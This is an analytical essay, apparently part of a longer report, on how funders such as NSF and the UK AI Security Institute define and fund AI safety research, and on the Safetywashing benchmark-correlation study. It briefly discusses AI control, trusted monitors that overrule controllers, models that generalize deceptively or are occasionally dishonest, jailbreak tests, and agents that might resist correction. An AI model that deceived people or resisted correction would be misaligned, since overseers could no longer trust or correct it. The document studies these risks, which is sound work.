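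Every proposal had to contain four sections, and NSF would return it without review if one was missing. The "Components" section described the parts of the system and why they suited it. "Rationale" explained in plain language what safety meant for the whole system and why it was critical. The "Safety Plan" stated the conditions under which the system would be safe and gave a technique for checking how safe it was. "Validation" described how the applicants would test that technique.

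The stopping car from André Platzer's project fits this form closely. Its components are a camera, a trained network that estimates the distance to an obstacle as *d*, and a brake controller. The rationale is that the car must never hit the obstacle. The safety plan would assume that the brakes always slow the car at a rate of at least *b* and that *d* exceeds the true distance by no more than, say, two meters. It would then give a method for proving that *v*²/2*b* ≤ *d* − 2, where *v* is the car's speed. For validation, the group would drive a small model car at a wall.

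Control engineers already write papers in much this way. This is harder for researchers who study whether chatbots deceive their users, because it is much harder to define exactly what a safe conversation is and under what conditions it stays safe. But NSF made such projects possible by allowing applicants to define safety by experiment rather than by proof.

Required proposal sections can fill up with stock phrases, as happened with NSF's "broader impacts" statements. The safety plan is harder to fake because it requires an explicit assumption and a technique that an expert can examine. But a group with a finished technique could meet this requirement without doing anything new. As in 2015, the published criteria included the team's qualifications and resources, but not whether the work would go ahead without the grant.

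### Four exclusions

NSF also listed four kinds of research that it would not fund. The examples in the table are invented.

| Excluded research | A project it would catch | A similar project that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Applying existing methods without any safety characteristics | Using a standard network to forecast electricity demand | Bounding how wrong the forecast can be in a record heat wave |
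| Studying learning-enabled systems without also studying their safety | Teaching a warehouse robot to pick faster | Guaranteeing that the robot's arm never enters a worker's space |
| Improving safety mainly as a by-product of better standard scores | Raising a pedestrian detector's average accuracy | Reducing the number of pedestrians it misses in fog |
| Securing systems against adversaries | Stopping vandals from fooling a car with stickers on a stop sign | Recognizing stop signs that snow has partly covered |

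The third exclusion deals most directly with relabeling, because almost any improvement in accuracy prevents some accidents and so could be presented as safety research. For example, a detector might miss 2 percent of pedestrians in clear weather and 20 percent in fog, with 5 percent of all pedestrians appearing in fog. Overall, it would miss 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 percent. Halving the misses in clear weather would lower the total to 1.95 percent, while halving the misses in fog would lower it only to 2.4 percent.

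NSF would probably have rejected the first project and considered the second, even though the first prevents more accidents if these figures match real traffic. The exclusion is still a reasonable way to direct money to work that needs it, because companies and other funders already have strong reasons to improve average accuracy. NSF did not give this reason. It wrote only that safety requires more than accuracy, efficiency and scale, and that a fixed set of test cases gives limited assurance about how a system will behave in new conditions.

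People on LessWrong disagreed about how much the exclusion covered. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* describes it as ruling out research that would also do a lot to advance capabilities. One commenter thought it ruled out only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard tests. On this reading, a project that gave researchers new insight into how a model works would remain eligible, even if the insight was more useful for building powerful models than for making them safe. The commenter's reading is closer to the exclusion's wording, which mentions standard performance metrics but not advances in capabilities.

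Ordinary robustness research would avoid the first three exclusions, because NSF named robustness first in its list of what safety could mean. The list also included reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare disasters, safe behavior in unfamiliar settings and reliability when people make mistakes. By this definition, a group that had always measured how classifiers perform on blurred or snowy photographs was already measuring safety. It could keep its research question, but it would have to write the four sections and explain how the result applied to a whole system.

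The ban on security research removed one part of that field, at least on paper. NSF accepted work on unusual or shifted inputs but not on those an adversary chooses. The mathematics often makes no distinction. In adversarial training, researchers choose a model's settings *θ* to minimize

max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*), taken over all changes *δ* no larger than *ε*

where *L* measures the model's error on the input *x*. The change *δ* can stand for an attacker's best move or for the worst that fog and dirt could do to the camera. An applicant could therefore keep the method and remove the attacker from the introduction, though reviewers might then ask whether nature ever produces such changes. NSF did not explain this exclusion either. It already had a separate program for cybersecurity research, which may be the reason.

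Open Philanthropy had recently funded some robustness researchers who worked on such attacks. The same work could therefore count as safety research for Open Philanthropy but fall outside the scope of a safety program it was helping to fund.

### The first 11 awards

NSF made 11 awards in the first round, after expecting to make about nine. They totaled $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. According to NSF's short descriptions, most of the projects concern machines that move or control something physical. One group would build a supervisor that monitors a home robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. Others would stress-test driving software with rare but realistic situations, or keep power grids stable during unexpected events. Two projects concern safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Only two are mainly about systems that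 generate content, such as ChatGPT.

The announcement lists universities but not investigators, some of whom can be identified from other documents. Mallon (2023) interviewed the lead researcher of one project for *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, and *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) names the participants in a workshop for the program's grantees and other researchers. For three of the four projects below, the likely investigators are workshop participants from the universities listed for those projects, so the comparisons are less certain than those for the 2015 grants.

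Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania planned to link a robot's training before deployment with its operation afterward. They would first train it on disturbances they could predict. Once deployed, the robot would recognize situations outside its training, balance caution against the value of learning more, and send the new data back to the designers. Matni told Mallon that a four-legged robot learns little from walking on flat ground and much more from slipping on oil. He wanted a theory to identify such "safety rich" data.

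The project is best classified as partly a new line of research and partly a continuation of earlier work, whose methods it carried forward. In "On the sample complexity of the linear quadratic regulator", first posted in 2017, Matni and four colleagues worked out how much data a designer needs to control an unknown system almost as well as a known one. The new project applied the same kind of question to safety. Matni also told Mallon that engineers everywhere were doing versions of the idea ad hoc, and that he wanted to make it systematic.

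Matni's project also shows how loosely NSF's terms could be read. The agency asked for "end-to-end" safety, which people usually take to mean a guarantee for a whole system instead of its separate parts. Matni said openly that his team had taken "a slightly different tack" and understood the phrase as covering a system's design and its deployment. NSF accepted this. His reading is reasonable, since many accidents happen when conditions change after the design is finished, but a phrase that can be read this broadly would exclude few projects.

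The project from Illinois and South Carolina, which proposed a design called Data-enabled Simplex, is closer to a plain continuation of earlier work. In the original Simplex design, which is decades old, a sophisticated but unproven controller runs a machine while a monitor watches. If the machine comes close to leaving the region where it is safe, a simple controller with proven behavior takes over. Naira Hovakimyan of Illinois and Xiaofeng Wang of South Carolina, both workshop participants, had published a version for faulty machines with Lui Sha in 2013. The new project kept the same safety claim but applied it to a harder problem, a machine that would learn and adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles.

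Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison planned to detect data that differ from a system's training data. Sharon Li, who attended the workshop from Wisconsin, had published a well-known method for this with two colleagues by 2018, so this project also looks like a continuation. Thomas Dietterich studied nearly the same problem with his grant from the Future of Life Institute, and NSF explicitly asked for work on it in its call.

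The fourth project, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Illinois, has the strongest case for being new. Its researchers would check and enforce safety limits on AI systems that generate sequences, such as text. Huan Zhang of Illinois had developed leading tools for verifying neural networks, and Kai-Wei Chang of UCLA had helped show in 2016 that software trained on news articles picks up gender stereotypes. Verification and fairness research had mostly been separate, and proofs about text generators were rare.

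NSF made its broadest safety claims about this project. According to the announcement, the work would reduce unexpected failures, prevent bias and discrimination, align AI systems with human values and build public trust. None of the other ten descriptions mentions bias. One set of algorithms seems unlikely to do all four things, but agencies write announcements for the public, and the researchers may have promised much less in their proposal.

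### Robots as the original purpose

The grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025. In their account of the meeting, Alur and colleagues write that the need for safety in robots and other autonomous systems was the "catalyst" for the program. They add that most of its investigators come from control theory, from the study of machines run by software, or from formal methods, the field that includes verification.

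Larks was therefore right that NSF's money would go largely to established academics in related fields. The prediction that they would also have to reframe their work fits less well, because control engineers already had their own definition of safety. They specify a set of safe states, such as all the positions in which a drone is clear of the ceiling, and call the system safe if it can never leave that set once it starts inside. A researcher who had spent 20 years publishing proofs that systems meet this definition did not take the word "safety" from Open Philanthropy. Much of the call already used the engineers' terms, such as safety specifications and environmental assumptions.

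Relabeling is therefore a poor description of most of the awards for which there is evidence. In this program, NSF had largely adopted the researchers' terms, not the reverse. Even so, much of the work might have been done without the program. NSF had funded similar robotics research under Smart and Autonomous Systems and could presumably have funded some of these projects through its ordinary programs. Alur and colleagues argue that government should fund safety research because companies find it hard to make money from it. That is a good reason to expect companies to do too little of it, but it doesn't show what other federal grants would have covered.

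Besides robotics, the 2023 call mentioned medicine, criminal justice, finance, and general-purpose systems that others might later adapt. The failures the program was meant to prevent included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. The call also invited methods for examining the internal logic of trained models. It thus covered concerns of both robotics researchers and people worried about advanced AI, but many more of the first awards went to the robotics side, either because robotics researchers submitted more proposals or because the four sections suited them better. NSF published no figures on rejected proposals that would show which.

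Open Philanthropy had categorized its $5 million under potential risks from advanced AI. The mix of awards may have been disappointing for that purpose, although a simple trusted monitor that can overrule a complicated controller might also be useful for advanced systems. Open Philanthropy had agreed to the call's wording and knew that NSF would choose the winners, so nobody misled it about the kind of research it was funding.

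The workshop's organizers treated the program's idea of safety as too narrow. They invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory because most grantees lacked that expertise. Participants sorted definitions of safety into three types: staying within permitted states, withstanding adversaries, and having behavior and limits that users can understand. The 2023 call had excluded research on withstanding adversaries, yet one of the workshop's four working groups spent the day on attacks and defenses.

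Alur and colleagues also criticize research on robust vision, which is among the work that fits the call most easily. They write that this research often considers only tiny mathematical changes to an image, while real trouble comes from rain, fog or alterations people make to a scene. They recommend that researchers study threats missing from a system's training and develop tests closer to real conditions. If reviewers had applied this standard in 2023, it would have been harder to win funding for routine robustness research by giving it a new introduction.

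### After the second round

NSF held the second competition in January 2024 as planned. If it spent the full $20 million, about $9 million remained for that round. Alur and colleagues describe the 2023 and 2024 calls as the program's "first two iterations" and argue for a research program that would bring together specialists in human interaction, learning theory, language models and formal methods. They had an interest in this recommendation, since many of the participants would be natural candidates for the money.

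No third call under the same name appears in the public record, and NSF has archived the solicitation. The original budget covered only fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so the program may have ended on schedule. A four-year project from the first round could run until about 2027, after which its investigators must write a public report on what they did. Readers will be able to use these reports to compare the finished research with the same groups' earlier papers.

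## Two British funding calls with different definitions of safety

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body formerly named the AI Safety Institute, opened a grant program in October 2024 for work on protecting society from the effects of AI. In July 2025 it opened another, offering much larger sums for work on making AI systems behave as people intend. A project could be a good fit for one program and ineligible for the other.

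| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| **What safety means** | Protecting societies and infrastructure from the risks of AI in use | Making AI systems pursue people's goals and stay under human control |
| **Budget** | £4 million at first | £15 million at launch, over £27 million awarded |
| **Size of grant** | Up to £200,000 over 12 months | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
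| **Who could apply** | Organizations based in the UK, with up to 30 percent of the money for foreign partners | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country |
| **Applications** | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| **Shortlisted** | 82 | 101 |
| **Awards** | 20 | At least 60 |

In both programs the institute wanted proposals that were innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable, and for the Alignment Project it also assessed whether the team could deliver. About one application in 15 succeeded in the systemic program and about one in 13 in the Alignment Project. The programs differed mainly in the amount of money and in what the institute considered relevant.

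### Protecting society

UK AISI's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), defines systemic safety as the attempt to safeguard societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment. It contrasts this with model safety, the testing and improvement of AI models themselves. The scope was "deliberately broad" and included the economy, education, media, law and health.

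The institute kept the call broad because it wanted researchers to tell it which problems AI was likely to cause over the next two to five years, and because it hoped to fund groups it had "little awareness of" or had underestimated. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the budget was due to rise from £4 million to £8.5 million as the program progressed.

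UK AISI excluded research on models. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the boundary with AI-generated misinformation. Projects could look for ways to build users' trust in legitimate content, even when AI output is often unreliable, but could not retrain a model to make its output more factual.

Suppose some psychologists have spent years studying whether labels giving an article's source help readers tell true articles from false ones. They show volunteers both kinds, with and without labels, and record how many of each the volunteers believe. For the systemic call, the group could propose the same experiment with false articles written by a chatbot. This would be relabeling if the group had planned to run the experiment anyway, even though the new description would be accurate.

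The institute's wording might still improve the research, because a group that wanted to answer the institute's question would have to report both belief in true articles and belief in false ones. Otherwise, a group could measure success by the gap between the two, which is 20 percentage points here. A warning that makes readers suspicious of everything might reduce belief in false articles to 20 percent and in true ones to 45 percent. The gap would widen to 25 points even though trust in legitimate content had fallen.

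Fairness researchers could also have applied with little change to their work. The institute listed misallocated resources and the reinforcement of social biases among the risks of AI in emergency services. A group that had audited lending software could use the same methods to check whether software that ranks emergency calls underrates serious calls from some neighborhoods more than others. An audit of the software alone might have counted as research on a model, but the group could make it systemic by also studying how dispatchers use the rankings. None of the 20 winning titles mentions fairness or bias, and the institute did not publish the rejected applications.

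A funder trying to start a field may want these projects, because the psychologists could begin at once and most researchers cannot master a new discipline in twelve months. The institute also required grantees to attend regular meetings and present work in progress, which could lead them to new questions about AI even if their first project was an old one.

Reviewers had little time to find out how old a project was. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, asked them for about three hours during a single week in its open invitation to reviewers, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024). More than 150 people took part, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. If three reviewers read each of the 300 applications, each reviewer had about six to read and half an hour for each. The institute also warned that it might choose part of the shortlist at random, which would have made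 polished wording slightly less useful.

One of the 20 awards clearly builds on an older idea. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, published "The Possibility of Parity" in 2002, and her project with the roboticist Nick Hawes is called "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". Two options are on a par if neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law above or below one in music. If the two were equally good, an extra £100 in the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice, but most people would still be undecided. A machine that scores each option with a single number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

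The project does not look like relabeling, because how to apply parity to machines is a different question from whether parity exists. But it does look like research on AI models, which the institute had excluded, and the institute describes this part of its portfolio as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory". Either the institute applied the exclusion loosely or the proposal had a societal side that the title and this short description omit.

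### Making AI systems do what people intend

For the Alignment Project, UK AISI defined alignment as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Applicants had to address one of two questions set out in the institute's *Our priority research areas*. One was how to design systems that do not attempt actions that endanger collective security. The other was how to prevent such actions when a system attempts them, a problem known as AI control.

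The program was large for its field. Its initial funding was £15 million, or about $20 million. By the calculation in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had given roughly $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. New partners then raised the program's total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The institute wanted people from outside the field to apply. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 research areas, including information theory and cryptography, economic theory, cognitive science, and learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn from data). UK AISI advised applicants to go straight to their own specialty and encouraged anyone who saw a connection between their research and the two questions to submit a proposal.

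### How the institute turned a discipline into alignment problems

For each topic, UK AISI's *Learning Theory* summarizes a scientific problem, explains why it matters for alignment, and lists specific questions. Generalization is one example. Suppose a model *f* gives helpful answers to every possible input, while another model, *g*, gives the same answers as *f* on the training data but harmful answers to some other inputs. Both have the same training error, so a developer cannot use it to tell them apart.

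Whether a developer gets helpful or deceptive behavior depends on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to produce some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Learning theorists already study inductive bias to explain why models perform well on new data. The institute asks which training methods and network designs favor helpful over deceptive behavior. A theorist can't answer this with a standard accuracy score and would need some way to define or measure deception.

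The institute also asks for a different guarantee from the limits on average error that learning theorists often prove. A system that is honest in 99.9 percent of cases could be dishonest 1,000 times in a million, and one of those times might be enough to cause a disaster. The institute asks whether researchers can restrict what a system is able to do in those remaining cases.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* does something similar for psychology. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, so the raters' predictable mistakes become part of the training. Suppose 1,000 people rate an answer and each is wrong by about 10 points in a random direction. Their average will typically be wrong by only about 0.3 points. If they all also overrate confident answers by 3 points, the average for a confident answer will be about 3 points too high, however many people take part. A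 psychologist who studies overconfidence could test for this error, but would have to collect ratings of AI answers.

Other questions on the learning theory list need no such change. The institute asks why some batch sizes work better than others, what determines how quickly models improve with size, and why batch normalization is so effective. Researchers have been trying for years to explain batch normalization, a common technique for rescaling the signals inside a network during training. The institute reasonably wants to know whether the gaps between theory and practice matter, but a group already studying batch normalization could submit its next paper as a proposal and copy the institute's explanation of why such work helps with alignment.

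UK AISI loosened the scope further when it answered applicants' questions in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). It accepted research on security and data privacy if applicants linked it to AI safety and security risks, and it was open to innovative topics outside its listed priorities.

### Five funded projects

The public descriptions of five awards each match a question in the agenda, but some of the projects were much closer to it than others when they began.

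Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a method for training AI models that Silverstein and a colleague had already developed. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that the method's behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict. The researchers will examine whether they can use this to steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This part of the project is close to the institute's question about inductive bias and most clearly belongs in an alignment program. The researchers will also study whether a change to the network makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI developer would want to know.

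The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply mechanism and information design, the study of how rules and information affect people's choices. One of their topics is "memory design". A developer can make an AI system forget what it has learned about a situation, but an employer cannot make a worker forget. Their tools are well established, but this topic arises from a difference between machines and people, so they could not have addressed it just by writing a new introduction to an old economics paper.

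Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. This is plainly an alignment question. John Duchi and colleagues will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. This also fits the agenda, although a statistician could present much the same problem as survey design.

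LawZero, a nonprofit founded by AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. The project is clearly relevant, but LawZero was already working on it and might have continued the work with other donations. Open Philanthropy had raised the same doubt about some of the 2015 grants to organizations concerned with advanced AI.

The institute and Stanford chose to publicize these five, so they may fit the agenda better than the other awards do.

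### Who could afford to change topic

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but its other rules favored applicants who could use skills they already had. The institute asked for the team's five most relevant research outputs and warned that it was less likely to approve people without evidence of successful work in the field. It would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills. It also recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for the program as a whole.

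The institute tried to discourage routine continuations. Proposals had to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", and applicants had to explain in a short budget statement why they needed the program's money. This came close to testing whether the work would have happened without the program, but a group can need money for a project that another funder would also have supported.

In March 2025, the institute opened a separate program, the Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000. UK AISI's *Grants* asks applicants to that fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The published criteria for the systemic grants and the Alignment Project contain no such sentence.

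### What a broad call gains and loses

The institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the systemic program to look for opportunities in the Alignment Project. The psychologists with the article labels would have had to change their research to follow this suggestion. They could, for example, test whether people rate chatbot answers higher when the answers cite impressive sources, even if the answers are wrong. This would be an alignment question because developers train models on such ratings, and it would require new data. If the psychologists kept their old experiment and only added a paragraph about alignment, a reviewer could see that the experiment didn't measure anything about an AI system's behavior or training.

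Their systemic application would not have had this mismatch, because the study of labels really was about trust in legitimate content. Under a definition that broad, almost any study of how society copes with technology can accurately be called safety research. Whether a project has been relabeled then depends entirely on whether the work would have happened without the grant, which reviewers cannot observe. Under a narrower definition, they can at least check whether the methods fit the problem described in the introduction. Open Philanthropy made this check easier still in its 2025 call by specifying some of the tests it wanted.

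A funder can get this advantage without limiting itself to a few disciplines. The Alignment Project attracted applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winners included economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Larger grants and worldwide eligibility probably explain much of the response, but the institute had also defined the problem fairly narrowly and left the choice of methods open. A narrow definition excludes problems that the funder has not thought of, and the institute had created the systemic program partly to discover those.

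### Plans for further rounds

The institute had planned a second phase of systemic grants, with larger awards based on what the first projects found. Those projects were due to start in February 2025 and run for a year. The institute does not appear to have opened a second phase by late 2026. It had also expected to reopen the Alignment Project in summer 2026. By mid-August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described another such program that year as unlikely, though the institute still expected to run other academic grant programs.

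It does not appear to have published an evaluation of either program. Each Alignment Project grantee must submit a final report, which staff will compare with the outcomes agreed at the start. Like the annual renewals in the 2015 competition, this check does not test whether the research would have happened without the grant.

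## Does robustness, verification or fairness work count as safety research?

Accusing a laboratory of passing off ordinary machine learning as safety research assumes a boundary between the two, and the funders described so far drew it in different places. NSF excluded work on adversaries that Open Philanthropy had been funding, and the UK institute ran two programs with quite different definitions. Researchers have tried to find the boundary by measuring which safety tests differ from tests of general ability and by arguing about what "safety" should cover.

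### A statistical test

Ren, Basart and colleagues, many of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, worried that a developer could train a larger model, get higher scores on tests presented as measuring safety, and announce progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), they compared each test with a single measure of capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do in general, to find out which tests allow this.

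The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and similar abilities. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights *w* add up to 1, and the capabilities score of model *i* is entry *i* of *Bw*. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models.

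Next, they set each safety test's scale so that higher scores meant safer models, and computed its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. The correlation is 100 percent if both measures rank the models in the same order and −100 percent if the orders are opposite.

Five invented models and two ability tests are enough to show the calculation:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted |
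|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 65 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 55 | −0.35 | 45 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.35 | 55 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 70 | 35 |

The mathematics scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so model D is half a standard deviation above average in mathematics. It is exactly average in reading. With two positively correlated tests, the method gives both the same weight, 1/√2 or about 0.71, so D's capabilities score is 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0 = 0.35.

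From least to most capable, the order is A, C, B, D, E. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Ranking the models by truthfulness instead of capability only swaps B and C, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. For resistance to attacks, they add up to 26 and the correlation is −30 percent. A developer who trained a more capable sixth model could expect it to score well on truthfulness without any safety research, but could not expect it to score well on resistance to attacks.

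Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. The ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at about 68 percent on average. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis using the amount of computation used to train each model instead of the capabilities score, and got similar results.

### Results for robustness, calibration, bias and truthfulness

About half of the safety tests turned out to follow capabilities closely, and most research areas had tests on both sides.

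| Area | Tests that follow capabilities | Tests that do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Robustness (text)** | Questions written to fool older models (82%); questions with typos and paraphrases (66%) | Three kinds of jailbreak (−28% to −43%) |
| **Robustness (images)** | Natural photographs that classifiers find hard (98%) | Tiny changes computed to cause errors (−42%) |
| **Calibration** | Brier score (96% for text, 99% for images) | Root mean squared calibration error (20% and 15%) |
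| **Bias** | Stereotype questions whose text supplies the answer (77%) | Stereotype questions with no clear answer (−37%); decisions about loans, scholarships and similar matters (33%) |
| **Truthfulness** | Choosing the right answer despite common misconceptions (81%) | Written answers, scored for truth alone (33%) |

Performance in the typical robustness experiment, which uses imperceptibly altered photographs, does not follow capabilities. Performance on naturally difficult photographs is almost indistinguishable from ordinary accuracy. Adding typos and paraphrases to text questions made little difference to their correlation with capabilities, which was already 62 percent for the original questions. Ren and colleagues suspect that some of these older tests measured something distinct when models were weaker. A robustness project could therefore have been separate from capabilities when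 a funder approved it and look like capabilities work today.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 70 percent of them. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, mixes this with accuracy. For a model that is right with probability *p* and always states confidence *c*, one version of the score is

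(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

A model that is right 60 percent of the time and claims 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and claims 85 percent scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. Lower is better, so the second model wins even though its confidence is off by ten points. Root mean squared calibration error uses only the first term, so it correctly favors the first model. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they consider it highly misleading across models and recommend the calibration error in both cases.

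The truthfulness results depend just as much on the scoring. The correlation for written answers was 33 percent when the score counted only truth, which let a model do well by declining to comment, and 73 percent when the score also rewarded informative answers.

Fairness research did better than its reputation among some safety researchers suggests. The three commonly used bias tests that Ren and colleagues chose all had low correlations with general capabilities. Developers can still pick the wrong version of a test. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on questions whose text supplies the answer as a safety measure, when those questions were meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

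Tests of subjects closer to the traditional center of AI safety correlated more strongly with general capabilities. Two tests of whether people or AI judges prefer a model's answers, which researchers often use to measure alignment, had correlations of 62 and 79 percent. Two tests used in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors, had correlations of 78 and 89 percent. A funder who required a low correlation would have more reason to question some alignment proposals than a fairness proposal.

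Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to whether a property such as robustness is just another capability. One can argue that it is, because self-driving cars are rare for lack of robustness. One can also argue that it isn't, because resistance to poison does not make a person more intelligent. Both arguments sound reasonable, and each fits some of the test results.

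The main analysis does not cover verification. It also leaves out anomaly detection, the subject of Thomas Dietterich's 2015 project, because there were no well-established tests for it. Larger networks are generally harder to verify, so a verification test might well have a negative correlation, but that is a guess.

### Why the test cannot detect relabeling

Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one of three sources of safetywashing, along with corporate public relations and the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. They argue that researchers have an incentive to describe work in terms of safety to appeal to grantmakers, even when it mainly advances capabilities. They give no examples or figures for this.

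The correlation test also addresses a different concern from relabeling. It indicates whether a safety score can be separated from general ability, but it doesn't measure additionality, which is whether a grant led to work that would not have happened otherwise. A group that has studied tiny changes to photographs for ten years would pass the test even if a safety grant changed nothing about its work, while a translation group that began studying misconceptions only because of a grant could fail.

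A low correlation does not establish relevance either, since a test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a test is good.

One objection is that these correlations compare different models, whereas safety researchers usually try to improve a given model. Suppose a new training method raises a model's truthfulness score from 40 to 50 and leaves its mathematics and reading scores unchanged. That would be progress on truthfulness, even if the test has a 90 percent correlation with general capability across models. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often drop controls for general capability. For example, early work on robustness to blur and noise used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later papers gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason to distrust a developer's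 publicity, but it is less of a problem for a funder, who can require such controls as a condition of the grant.

The samples are also small and uneven. The 26 chat models are not independent, since eight of them are different sizes of Qwen1.5. Even if they were independent, a correlation of 33 percent would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 60 percent, so a result below the cutoff of 40 is weak evidence that the true correlation is below it. In the test of tiny changes to photographs, more than 50 of the roughly 60 models were versions of four networks, mostly trained to resist changes of various sizes. Such training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, which may explain much of the negative correlation.

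It is harder to say whether safety research must be separable from capabilities at all. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave aside problems that larger models will probably solve. NSF applied a similar rule, perhaps for similar reasons, when it excluded projects that improved safety mainly by raising scores on standard metrics. But a hospital that relies on a model this year gets no benefit from the accuracy of its successor. The advice makes most sense for a funder who cares about the long run and expects companies to pay for better models anyway.

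Ren and colleagues also do not believe that more capable models are safer overall. On tests that reward ignorance of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the correlations between scores and capability were between −81 and −88 percent. Ren and colleagues approve of these tests because a developer could not use them to advertise a larger model as safer. Taken literally, though, correlations this strong mean that capability largely determines these scores too, with more capable models scoring lower.

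The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might produce different correlations. Ren and colleagues also concluded that AI safety should mean research goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. Two papers from 2025 define the field in ways that conflict with that definition.

### The case for a broad definition

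In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define a project as AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, the harm can be a biased loan decision or a terrorist attack, and the project counts even if larger models would eventually solve the problem on their own.

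The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to agree with this definition, but they distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides how they apply a word. Their complaint is that, in practice, safety researchers and organizations often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, even though it clearly satisfies the definition.

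Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. In their view, the broad definition explains what existing safety research has in common and encourages people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. The choice has practical effects because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts. They want researchers on social harms to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

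Under this definition, fairness research is safety research, and robustness and verification work qualifies when researchers pursue it to prevent harm. But the word "aims" makes the definition hard for funders to apply. Two groups might run the same experiment on altered photographs, one to make cars safer and the other out of curiosity about how networks generalize. Only the first would be doing safety research, but if both tailored their proposals to a safety funding call, a reviewer might not be able to tell them apart.

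In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad view of AI safety from a review of published papers. They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe," "robust" or "align," and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates, kept 383, and sorted those into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data and corrupted inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, such as an agent that might resist correction.

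Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this literature as an extension of older engineering work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or its future, may cause three problems. It may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

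Their review is good evidence that many robustness researchers describe their work as safety research, but weaker evidence that the description is accurate. The reviewers included "robust" in their search terms, so they were bound to find robustness papers, and they kept only papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI. A relabeled paper could pass this filter with one sentence in its introduction. Some work in the largest group, on low classification accuracy and poor generalization, is also close to what Ren and colleagues would call capabilities research.

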